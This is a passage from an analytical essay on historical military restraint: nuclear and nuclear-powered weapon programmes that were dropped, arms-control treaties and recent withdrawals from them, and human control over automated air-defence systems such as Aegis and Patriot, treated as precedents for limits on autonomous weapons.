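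De Klerk's reasons for giving up South Africa's nuclear weapons are still disputed. In *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, van Wyk and Möser (2019) draw on archives and interviews to describe several causes that came together. An agreement in December 1988 had provided for foreign troops to leave Angola and for Namibia to become independent, and the Soviet Union was withdrawing from the region. De Klerk also wanted to end South Africa's isolation. He later said that such a bomb was meaningless in "what was essentially a bush war". Foreign ministry officials had argued similarly in a secret paper of September 1988. They asked against whom anyone could use the weapon in the open spaces of Africa, and pointed out that keeping enemies guessing had stopped neither guerrilla attacks nor sanctions.

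The other explanation is that the white government expected to lose power and did not want the African National Congress (ANC), Nelson Mandela's party, to inherit the bombs. Niel Barnard, the head of intelligence at the time, called this an important reason, but de Klerk never gave it as one. Waldo Stumpf, who helped dismantle the weapons, denied that de Klerk feared the ANC would use them irresponsibly, but said handing them over would have complicated an already difficult transition.

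According to South African History Online, the surviving South African records are inconclusive, and most participants denied the motive. But Van Wyk and Möser cite a November 1989 record in which the state's atomic energy corporation wanted to join the NPT quickly because the ANC might take over. That shows the corporation's officials' thinking, but not necessarily de Klerk's.

On either account, South Africa gave up its bombs when the enemy they were meant for was leaving. The government didn't replace them because it had no further use for them. The case shows that a state can destroy a working arsenal and stay disarmed, for 35 years so far, but it is weak evidence that a state will do so under pressure from a rival.

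### Project Pluto and its Russian successor

The United States spent seven years developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Pluto. Its engine was a ramjet, which uses the missile's speed to force air in at the front, then heats the air and pushes it out at the back. An ordinary ramjet burns fuel to heat the air, but Pluto's would have used a nuclear reactor, so the missile could have flown for as long as its parts survived.

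Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964) describes a missile that would fly at three times the speed of sound, or about 3,700 km per hour, and as low as 150 metres. It would carry more than 22 tonnes of bombs and could keep this up for at least 24 hours, long enough to circle the Earth twice. The magazine estimated that 100 of these missiles would cost less than $1 billion and match the striking power of 60 Polaris submarines. It also argued that no existing air defence could stop them, whereas an enemy might one day learn to shoot down ballistic missiles. These were enthusiasts' claims, and nobody ever tested them in flight.

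The engine worked when engineers tested it in Nevada in May 1964, running the reactor at full power for five minutes and producing 513 megawatts. On 1 July the Atomic Energy Commission and the US Air Force cancelled the project, which had cost $260 million.

Successful ground tests may have hastened Pluto's end, because the government could no longer use unanswered technical questions as a reason to delay a decision. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, considered America's existing missiles safe from attack for years to come and saw no need for new strategic weapons. His department wanted to keep Pluto going cheaply, at about $20 million a year. One congressional committee insisted that the Pentagon either plan a flight test or stop. Another then pointed out that the armed forces had stated no requirement for the missile, and left only $1 million to put the project in storage.

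Accounts differ on how much the danger mattered in the decision to cancel Pluto. According to a fact sheet from the Nevada National Security Site (2023), military critics worried about American allies, because the missile would have deafened, flattened and irradiated people along its route before it dropped any bombs. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* adds that officials thought the missile too provocative. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reported during the budget fight that engineers had reduced the radioactive release to a harmless level, and it described a dispute about money and military need. The fact sheet and Chapman University both say that ballistic missiles could already do the job. McNamara's department agreed, but the magazine argued that Pluto would carry more, be more accurate and be harder to stop. The Pentagon's confidence in ballistic missiles was probably the main reason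 for the cancellation, and the danger probably made Pluto easier to drop.

Russia has since taken up the idea, announcing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, in 2018 as one of several weapons meant to overcome American defences, according to Scientific American's *Here’s How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works* (2025). American officials linked the missile to an explosion in August 2019 that killed five Russian nuclear specialists. Russia's top general told Vladimir Putin that it flew 14,000 km in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025. Putin promised to move towards deploying it, according to Reuters' *Russia tested new nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile* (2025). In August 2026 both of Russia's missile-tracking aircraft arrived at an Arctic airfield. An analyst quoted in The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile*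 (2026) saw this as a possible sign of another test.

Burevestnik averaged about 930 km per hour in its 2025 test, a quarter of the speed the Americans had planned for Pluto. But Russia makes the same case for it that Pluto's supporters made in 1964, that a missile that flies low and takes any route can go around defences built to stop ballistic missiles. American missile defences have made this argument more attractive to Russia than it was to the United States in 1964, when ballistic missiles faced almost no defences.

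This is roughly what Dafoe's thesis predicts. A state could give up the weapon while it offered little advantage, and a rival developed it once conditions changed. But 61 years passed between Pluto's cancellation and Burevestnik's long flight, and it is far from clear that the new missile gives Russia much that its large ballistic missile force does not.

### The bomber that nobody could make light enough

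The US Air Force began work on a nuclear-powered bomber in 1946, well before Pluto. Such an aircraft could have stayed in the air for days and reached any target in the Soviet Union without refuelling, which made it very attractive before long-range missiles existed.

The main obstacle was the weight of the shielding needed to protect a crew from the reactor, which Air & Space Forces Magazine put at more than 45 tonnes. Pluto carried nobody, so it needed only about two tonnes to protect its electronics. Between 1955 and 1957 the air force flew a converted B-36 bomber 47 times with a small working reactor on board to study the shielding, but ordinary engines drove the aircraft. Engineers in Idaho ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, but no American aircraft ever flew on nuclear power.

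Fear of the Soviet Union helped keep the project going. In December 1958, the magazine Aviation Week reported that the Soviets were flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber, but the aircraft actually had conventional engines. Supporters in Congress wanted to speed up the American project. President Eisenhower refused, saying there was no reliable evidence of a Soviet nuclear aircraft.

President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered bomber on 28 March 1961. He told Congress that the country had spent nearly 15 years and about $1 billion on it, and that the prospect of a militarily useful aircraft was still remote. Maas, in Verfassungsblog, attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to worries about risk as well as cost. The air force already had B-52 bombers that could refuel in flight, and ballistic missiles were entering service on land and in submarines.

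The Soviet Union flew its own test reactor on a Tu-95 bomber in 1961 and dropped the idea later in the decade. The United States and the Soviet Union made no agreement about nuclear-powered bombers, but neither has built one since. At 65 years, this is the longest-lasting restraint of the Cold War cases. It is also one of the easiest to explain, because the engineers never came close to a useful aircraft. Eisenhower's refusal to rush the American program in response to a Soviet nuclear-powered bomber that did not exist is more interesting.

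### The neutron bomb

Jimmy Carter faced a decision about the neutron bomb, which engineers did know how to build. It is a small hydrogen bomb that releases more of its energy as fast neutrons and less as blast and heat. Neutrons pass through armour, so a one-kiloton neutron bomb could give tank crews about the same dose of radiation as an ordinary ten-kiloton bomb while knocking down far fewer buildings. NATO expected any war with the Soviet Union to begin with large tank forces advancing through West Germany, the country it was trying to protect. American officers wanted neutron warheads for artillery shells and a short-range missile called Lance.

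Walter Pincus revealed the plan in the Washington Post in June 1977. Critics called the bomb a weapon that killed people and spared property, and feared that its smaller blast would make leaders more willing to start a nuclear war. The Soviet Union ran a large propaganda campaign against it. In December, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed that both sides renounce the weapon, but the United States did not accept.

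On 7 April 1978 Carter deferred production of neutron weapons and said his final decision would depend on Soviet restraint. He kept the option open. New Lance and artillery warheads would be able to take the neutron parts, and that October he authorised making the parts but not assembling the weapons.

Participants disagreed about Carter's reasons. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, recalled in the memoir *Power and Principle* (1983) that Carter did not want the world to think of him as an ogre. Carter put more weight on the allies, who he believed would not commit to accepting the weapon until the United States built it. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, had taken political risks to support deployment, on the condition that at least one other continental country also accept the weapons, and he felt that Carter had let him down. These explanations are compatible,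 since a president with moral doubts would have been quicker to lose patience with hesitant allies.

The delay lasted a little over three years, until Ronald Reagan ordered full production in August 1981. American factories then built several hundred neutron warheads. It is hard to say whether competition forced the change. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and was deploying new missiles aimed at Europe, so it did not seem to be meeting Carter's condition of restraint. But Reagan had criticised the deferral from the start, and the Soviet Union had not gained an advantage from its own neutron bombs. In 1978 Brezhnev told visiting American senators that his country had tested one but never put it into production. Reagan's election seems to have mattered at least as much as the rivalry.

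Reagan's warheads were stored in the United States and never sent to Europe. On 27 September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including these. Gorbachev announced similar cuts a week later, also without a treaty. Technicians dismantled the last Lance warheads in 1996 and the last nuclear artillery shells in 2003, after the Soviet tank armies that the weapons were meant to stop had withdrawn.

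France announced in 1980 that it had also tested a neutron bomb, and China tested one in 1988, but neither seems to have deployed it. Jonathan Ray's *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (2015) describes the Chinese weapon as a technology kept in reserve. A government can thus protect itself against falling behind by developing a weapon without deploying it.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

People cite Japan most often, partly because a whole society there seems to have given up a superior weapon for centuries. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Tanegashima in 1543. Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers, and by the 1570s warlords were using massed gunners in battle. Tokugawa Ieyasu won control of the country in 1600, and his family ruled as shoguns until 1868.

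Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the story famous. Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth, argued that Japan had known how to fight with guns as well as any European country and then went back to the sword. From 1607 the shoguns brought gunmakers under central control, required permission for each order and bought fewer guns over time. Perrin thought this suited the samurai, a large warrior class whose skill and status depended on the sword and who disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill them from a distance. Japan was also hard to invade, which made giving up guns less dangerous. Perrin was thinking of nuclear weapons and wanted to show that people can choose to go backwards in military technology.

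Historians of Japan have since disputed most of this. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), David Howell shows that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them to hunt and to scare animals away from crops. The shogunate ordered a national survey of village guns in 1687 to register and restrict them, but it let many farmers keep theirs. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and samurai studied gunnery in specialised schools. The "250-year" firearms ban in Maas's Verfassungsblog list is therefore misleading, and Dafoe's statement that Japan lost the ability to make firearms also goes too far.

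Japan probably did make fewer guns for war, but it also had hardly any war. After the shogun's army put down a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, in which both sides used guns, the country had no major conflict for more than two centuries. Its gunsmiths had few customers who wanted better military weapons, and they kept making matchlocks while Europeans moved to newer designs. Some Japanese officers noticed the gap before Perry's ships arrived. In 1841 the gunnery expert Takashima Shūhan demonstrated modern European methods to the shogun's officials near Edo, now Tokyo.

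Perrin was right that the shoguns regulated firearms and that military technology can stand still for a very long time. But the shoguns had already beaten their rivals, and controlling guns made it harder for anyone else in Japan to challenge them. That is closer to a government disarming its subjects than to a state declining a weapon its enemies have.

### Decline, delay and reversal

| Case | Form of restraint | How long it lasted |
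|---|---|---|
| Swedish bomb | Delay from 1956, then a decision not to build | Since 1968 |
| South African bombs | Reversal after deployment | Since 1991 |
| Pluto | Reversal during development | Since 1964 in the United States; Russia now has a similar missile |
| Nuclear-powered bomber | Reversal during development | Since 1961 |
| Neutron bomb | Delay in 1978, then reversal in 1991 | The delay lasted three years; the withdrawal still holds |
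| Tokugawa firearms | At most a gradual and partial reversal | About two centuries, mostly at peace |

Sweden fits two categories because its parliament never approved a bomb, although its scientists had already done much of the work. None of these cases is a simple refusal. The 14 countries in Bleek's count that explored nuclear weapons without launching a programme are probably better examples of one, but they left fewer laboratories, budgets and arguments for historians to study.

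Sweden and the United States both delayed while keeping their technical options open, but with opposite results. In Sweden, the same party stayed in power while the public and the armed forces lost interest. Carter had no such coalition behind his deferral, and his successor could reverse it with one order because the parts were already in production.

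## When have agreements to limit weapons held, and when have they failed?

Carter's delay of the neutron bomb bound only his own government. An agreement between rivals ought to last longer, because a government that breaks it must expect the others to stop complying too. Since 1899, some limits have held for decades between enemies, while others collapsed in the first year of a war.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security, counts an agreement as successful if it restrains what states do, even if a few cheat or it later lapses. That standard is reasonable, but an agreement can meet it simply because nobody wants the weapon, so it also matters what governments stood to gain by breaking the agreement.

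### Bombs from balloons

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years. *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* (ICRC) also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", but applied only in wars between countries that had accepted it.

The time limit was an American idea. William Crozier, an army captain in the US delegation, argued that balloons drifted with the wind and would kill at random, but that a steerable aircraft might one day hit the right target and shorten a battle. The delegates therefore gave up a weapon that did not yet work, but only temporarily, so that they could reconsider once it did. Nobody seems to have broken the ban before it expired in 1905.

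In 1907 a second conference renewed the ban. The new text, reprinted as *Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives* (1915), extended it until the close of a third conference. Airships and aeroplanes were flying by 1907, and France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign. An Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. The war also prevented the third conference from meeting, so the declaration has never formally expired, though it has not restrained any country that had bombers.

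This case fits Hammes's rule that states adopt whatever is practical. In the Second World War, fear of retaliation worked slightly better than law. CNAS notes that Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to respond in kind. That restraint ended after German aircraft hit central London by mistake and Britain retaliated. Hitler had not held back from bombing Warsaw, because Poland could not bomb Berlin in return.

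### Submarines and merchant ships

After the German submarine campaign of 1917, the naval powers tried to make submarines follow the same rules as surface warships. The London Protocol of 1936 prohibited submarines from sinking a merchant ship before moving its passengers and crew to a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or persistently refused to stop. Lifeboats counted as safe only if land or another vessel was near and the weather was calm. Germany accepted the protocol the same year.

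A submarine could hardly obey these rules in a major war. A typical German U-boat carried about 45 men and had no room for another crew. To stop and search a ship, it had to surface, where one hit from a small gun could leave it unable to dive. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, so a U-boat that followed the rules risked being sunk by its target or by the aircraft that answered the call.

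On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a U-boat sank the liner Athenia without warning, killing more than 110 people. Its commander had mistaken the liner for an armed ship. Hitler ordered his navy to be more careful with passenger vessels, but the navy then won one exemption after another, and by August 1940 its submarines could sink nearly any ship around Britain on sight. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan only hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

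The Nuremberg war crimes tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, the German submarine commander, had broken the protocol. It did not base his sentence on that violation, because the British and American navies had also sunk ships without warning.

CNAS thinks a complete ban on submarines might have worked better, since states could not in practice follow rules that allowed submarines but limited how crews used them. That seems doubtful, because when Britain proposed abolishing submarines in the early 1920s, France, which had fewer battleships, refused. But CNAS is right that such limits are hard to follow in practice, and a rule that an operator must approve every drone attack could be hard to follow too whenever an enemy jams the radio link.

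### Why armies withheld gas

The ban on gas failed completely in the First World War but mostly held in the Second. The 1899 Hague conference had also prohibited projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. The declaration did not mention cylinders, but both sides were soon also firing gas shells, which it prohibited. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 people in the war and injured around a million more.

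The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and bacteria in war, but states could still make and store both. According to CNAS, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer consider themselves bound if an enemy broke it. For these countries, it amounted to a promise not to use these weapons first. Italy, which had ratified the protocol, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China.

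Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union entered the Second World War with poison gas or soon made it in quantity. Germany also produced about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything used in the previous war. The Nazis murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in their camps. Yet the three countries made no significant use of gas against one another's armies, even as they destroyed enemy cities.

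Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation for where gas was used and where it was not. Ethiopia and China could not retaliate with gas, while Germany was within reach of Allied bombers and its army depended on horses, which are hard to protect from gas. In 1943 a chemical expert reportedly told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. They could not, but the belief was enough to deter him. Fear of retaliation explains American restraint in the Pacific less well. By 1945 Japan had almost no way to strike back at the United States, yet American troops did not use gas, even though they were taking heavy losses against caves and bunkers where it would have worked well.

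In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues that an armed service's beliefs about how to fight decided which limits survived. German officers wanted quick advances, and gas slows an army that has to cross the ground it has poisoned. Most armies had treated gas as a nuisance between the wars and had not prepared to use it on a large scale. The German navy, by contrast, had built its plans around sinking merchant ships, and the rules limiting submarine attacks did not hold. Legro's comparison is persuasive because the submarine rules were more exact than the gas ban, so they should have outlasted it if clear law had been what mattered.

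Richard Price, another political scientist, thinks the armies' lack of preparation itself needs explaining. *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) traces it to a moral norm that began with the 1899 declaration. The delegates had singled out gas before anyone had an effective gas shell. Afterwards, governments that used gas felt obliged to offer an excuse, though nobody did so for artillery, which killed far more people. On Price's account, leaders came to treat the use of gas as a political decision rather than one for local commanders, and officers had little reason to build their careers or plans around it.

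British records partly support each of these explanations. In 1940 the government was ready to spray mustard gas on German troops landing on its beaches, so the norm would not have stopped Britain from using gas first in an emergency. In July 1944, while German flying bombs were hitting London, Winston Churchill asked his staff to study gas attacks on Germany and called it absurd to consider morality. The chiefs of staff advised against the attacks because gas would not be decisive and Germany would retaliate. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

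Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason gas was not used in the Second World War in Europe once both sides had stocks. Price and Legro explain better than fear of retaliation does why so few officers asked to use it. CNAS adds that gas had military value, if only because masks make it harder for soldiers to see, breathe and shoot, so the restraint cannot be explained entirely by gas being useless. Since then, governments have used gas mainly where they did not expect the other side to respond with gas, as Syria's government did against its own people.

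### Biological weapons

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States on 25 November 1969, without waiting for a treaty. The country had run an offensive programme since the Second World War and had biological agents ready for use. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." His officials had also concluded that biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would help poorer countries more than a nuclear power.

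The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It went further than the Geneva Protocol by banning the development, production and storage of biological weapons, but it provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors, but within about two years of signing, it was expanding a secret programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin,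 admitted its existence in 1992.

That was 17 years after the convention came into force. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an agreement whose violations take that long to detect lasts only if both sides value a payoff next year at 96 per cent or more of the same payoff now. By that measure both sides should have abandoned the convention, but the United States never restarted its programme, even though it had publicly voiced suspicions of the Soviet Union since 1980.

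The United States gave up biological weapons on its own while its main rival, the Soviet Union, went ahead with them, which counts against the conditional version of the inevitability claim. But restraint was easier for Nixon because he had a substitute. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads loses little deterrence by giving up anthrax. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The agreement had no verification, so they had no way to find out, and the American renunciation did not reassure them even though it was sincere.

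### Missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also signed in 1972, limited missile defences rather than missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that if the other could shoot down incoming warheads, it might strike first and survive the retaliation. A country facing such defences would usually build more missiles. The treaty allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, reduced to one site in 1974, and barred both from defending their whole territory.

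Each country checked the other with its own satellites. This worked fairly well because a missile defence needs very large radars. In 1983 American satellites spotted one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far inland, although the treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards. The Soviet government denied a violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. This cheating was easier to see than Biopreparat, and the United States could insist on a remedy.

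The treaty also survived Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield based partly in space. On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, arguing that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against third parties, namely terrorists and "rogue" states. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, ending the treaty.

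Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. On 14 June 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Putin later presented Burevestnik as one of Russia's answers to the American withdrawal.

Under the ABM Treaty, two enemies left themselves open to each other's missiles for thirty years, which shows that rivals can accept such a limit when each can see what the other is building. The treaty also shows that a limit between two countries depends on what they fear from others. Washington cited the danger from countries like North Korea, which was not bound by the treaty, as a reason to leave.

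### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban is a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese company was already advertising a portable one. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against blinding lasers. The Pentagon, which had opposed a ban, changed its position shortly before the final negotiations and cancelled the rifle laser.

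The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers covers weapons intended to blind people permanently, even if they have other combat functions. It does not cover rangefinders that might injure someone's eyes by accident, or "dazzlers" that blind people only temporarily. CNAS considers this one of the most successful bans, largely because it is so narrow. Armies gave up very little, because a dazzler can also stop a driver or a gunner. CNAS also thinks a ban on a new weapon lasts better if it is based on the weapon's intended use, since negotiators in 1995 could not predict how lasers would develop.

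No army has widely equipped its troops with blinding lasers in the 31 years since the ban, which shows that states can ban a weapon before it spreads. It is much weaker evidence that a ban can withstand competitive pressure, because no war has yet depended on having such a weapon, and a soldier who wants to disable an enemy at that range can shoot him. CNAS admits that it is not obvious why blinding a person is worse than killing one.

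### The landmine ban

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Treaty, is closer to a limit on autonomy than any of these agreements. It bans mines that go off when a person steps on them or comes near, but allows similar charges that a soldier detonates by remote control. In effect, it requires a human to decide when the explosive goes off.

A group of small and medium-sized powers led by Canada wrote the Ottawa Treaty outside the usual UN talks, where any country could block a decision. Members must never use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, must destroy their stocks within four years, and must clear mined land within ten. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all.

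China, Russia and the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States said it still needed mines in Korea, but for many years it behaved much like a member. It made no new mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. In 2024 it sent mines to Ukraine.

Five countries that border Russia have now left the treaty banning landmines. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025) traces when they joined, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) gives the dates they filed their withdrawals. Each withdrawal took effect six months after it was filed.

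| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five cited the danger from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russian minefields had done much to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023. In an interview carried by Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), Colonel Riku Mikkonen, who oversees military engineering for the Finnish army, told a news agency that what Finland learned from Ukrainians about mines was one reason for leaving.

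Finland wants to buy a million mines for about €100 million and to start producing them in 2028. Some would have tripwires, and others would explode when stepped on. Mikkonen said the army would lay no live mines in peacetime and would record the location of any it laid in a war. Poland has been asking manufacturers about contracts for millions more, according to Geekweek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* (2026).

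Ukraine, a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, has told the United Nations that it is suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign against mines, calls this unlawful. The 2026 edition, as reported in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), found that Ukraine had used antipersonnel mines. It also counted 6,929 people killed or injured worldwide by mines and unexploded weapons in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians. Lebanon joined the treaty while other countries were leaving, and 162 countries remain bound by it.

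### Lithuania and cluster munitions

Lithuania had already left the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans shells and bombs that scatter many smaller explosives over a wide area. Some of these explosives fail to go off at first, then kill people later. Lithuania's parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and on 6 March 2025 it became the first country to leave the convention.

Lithuanian officials argued that Russia was using cluster munitions in Ukraine and that it was too dangerous for a small country to deny itself a weapon that works against large numbers of troops. Lithuania had no cluster munitions, but withdrawing from the Convention on Cluster Munitions allowed it to buy some or let allies bring theirs. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined the convention, so the withdrawal also gave Lithuania the same freedom as its neighbours.

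The convention still had 124 member countries in September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026), which also reported a rise in civilian casualties. At a review conference in Laos that month, the members condemned any use of the weapons by anyone, according to a Cambodian official quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). Russia, Ukraine and the United States are not members.

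### What the threat changed

The exits are some of the best evidence that competition can weaken restraint. Capable governments had given up a useful weapon, watched a rival benefit from it in a nearby war, and changed their minds. There was little sign that one lobby or party was behind the decision, and Finland's parliament voted for withdrawal by 157 to 18. This is close to what one would expect from Dafoe's thesis.

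But the five countries knew that Russia had mines when they joined the treaty, and Lithuania stayed for 22 years. Russia's stocks mattered less than the likelihood that it would invade. Suppose that having no mines would leave a country 10 units worse off in a war, and that belonging to the treaty is worth 0.3 units a year in safer land and good relations. If the chance of war is 1 per cent a year, the expected loss from having no mines is 0.1 units a year, so the country stays in. Once the chance rises above 3 per cent, it does better to leave. A limit can therefore hold for decades and then fail quickly, even if the weapon hasn't changed.

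Most members of the treaty do not face that choice. Fear of Russia made its neighbours likely to withdraw but did not force all of them to. Norway borders Russia and has stayed in, perhaps because it relies more on its terrain or its other weapons, or because it helped to create the ban and values it more.

The treaty's rules may have led members to leave sooner. A member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the fighting ends. The drafters wanted to stop governments from abandoning the ban during a war, when it matters most, and Ukraine's attempt to suspend it suggests why. But the rule also gives a country that thinks an invasion is possible a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

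Finland could not start laying mines as soon as it left the mine ban treaty, because it had destroyed its old stocks and most of its partners are still in the treaty and cannot sell it new ones. Even if its plans go well, production will start about three years after it gave notice. During that time, a rival can see what is coming, and a later government can still change course. A country that left an agreement on autonomous weapons would have no such delay if its drones needed only a software update to attack without human approval.

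## Have militaries kept humans in decisions where seconds counted?

Since the 1980s, some air-defence crews have been able to switch their weapons to an automatic mode that fires without human approval. Leaders of nuclear states have also been tempted to automate, because a missile attack would give them only minutes to respond. These are the closest precedents for AI autonomy, because speed was the reason to automate and commanders had to decide how much to leave to machines.

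### Ships and tanks

The US Navy first sent Aegis to sea in 1983. The system connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. The navy wanted it because Soviet forces planned to fire many missiles at once, and a crew that had to approve every shot would have run out of time, as in the earlier time-budget example. Officers can choose to approve each shot or switch to a mode called Auto-Special, which Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes as shooting down incoming warheads "according to carefully programmed rules". The rules define a target by features such as its speed, height and direction.

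Active protection systems defend armoured vehicles, which have far less time. A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 300 metres per second covers 150 metres in half a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to something expected, and then still has to aim. Radars on the vehicle track the grenade, and a computer works out whether it will hit. If so, a launcher fires a burst of metal or a small charge to destroy it close to the vehicle. Wired notes that all this can happen before the crew knows about the attack. Israeli tanks have used one such system, Trophy, in combat since 2011.

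| | Aegis in Auto-Special mode | Active protection |
|---|---|---|
| What it attacks | Objects that match rules officers set beforehand | Rockets, grenades and missiles about to hit the vehicle |
| Where | Within range of the ship's missiles | Close to the vehicle |
| When | While the ship's officers leave the mode on | While the crew leaves the system on |
| What a person can do | Watch, and stop the system from firing | Turn the system off, but not stop a particular shot |

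People usually describe both as having a human on the loop. This overstates human control over active protection, because nobody can intervene within half a second. The safeguard against mistakes is that the system fires only at small, fast objects heading for the vehicle, although the blast can still injure soldiers standing nearby.

Requiring human approval has not always prevented disaster either. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had approved the shot. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, reported that it was descending towards the ship.

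### Patriot's two accidents

Patriot is an American air-defence system that the army began fielding in 1984. A human must approve each shot in its semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a human stops it. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles designed to fight at the edge of space. Almost any object at that height would have been a target in a nuclear war, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly.

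Early studies suggested that the automatic mode could not reliably handle unusual situations involving aircraft, so the army at first told crews not to use it. When Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, operators could not work through the engagements manually in time, so they switched to automatic.

The army was very pleased with Patriot after the war. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. Patriot had also failed in the opposite way during the war. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, one battery had been running for about 100 hours, and its clock had drifted by a third of a second. As a result, it looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong part of the sky, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers.

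In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed, and killed both airmen. Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired.

That precaution failed ten days later. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor locked on to an American F-18 and killed the pilot. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft.

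The army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do. The army's training had emphasised routine drills and taught them to trust the system without question. A general described the job to him as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley concluded that people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then correcting it at the right moment. He wrote that such a weapon becomes a "de facto fully automated system" in the hands of a poorly trained crew. Ding (2024) similarly argues that military accidents are often partly the fault of development methods that "set end-users up to fail".

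After the second accident, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, took away the crews' authority to fire even in self-defence. Crews now needed its specific approval for every shot, although a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. So the United States gave up speed during a war to regain control. The decision did little harm, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

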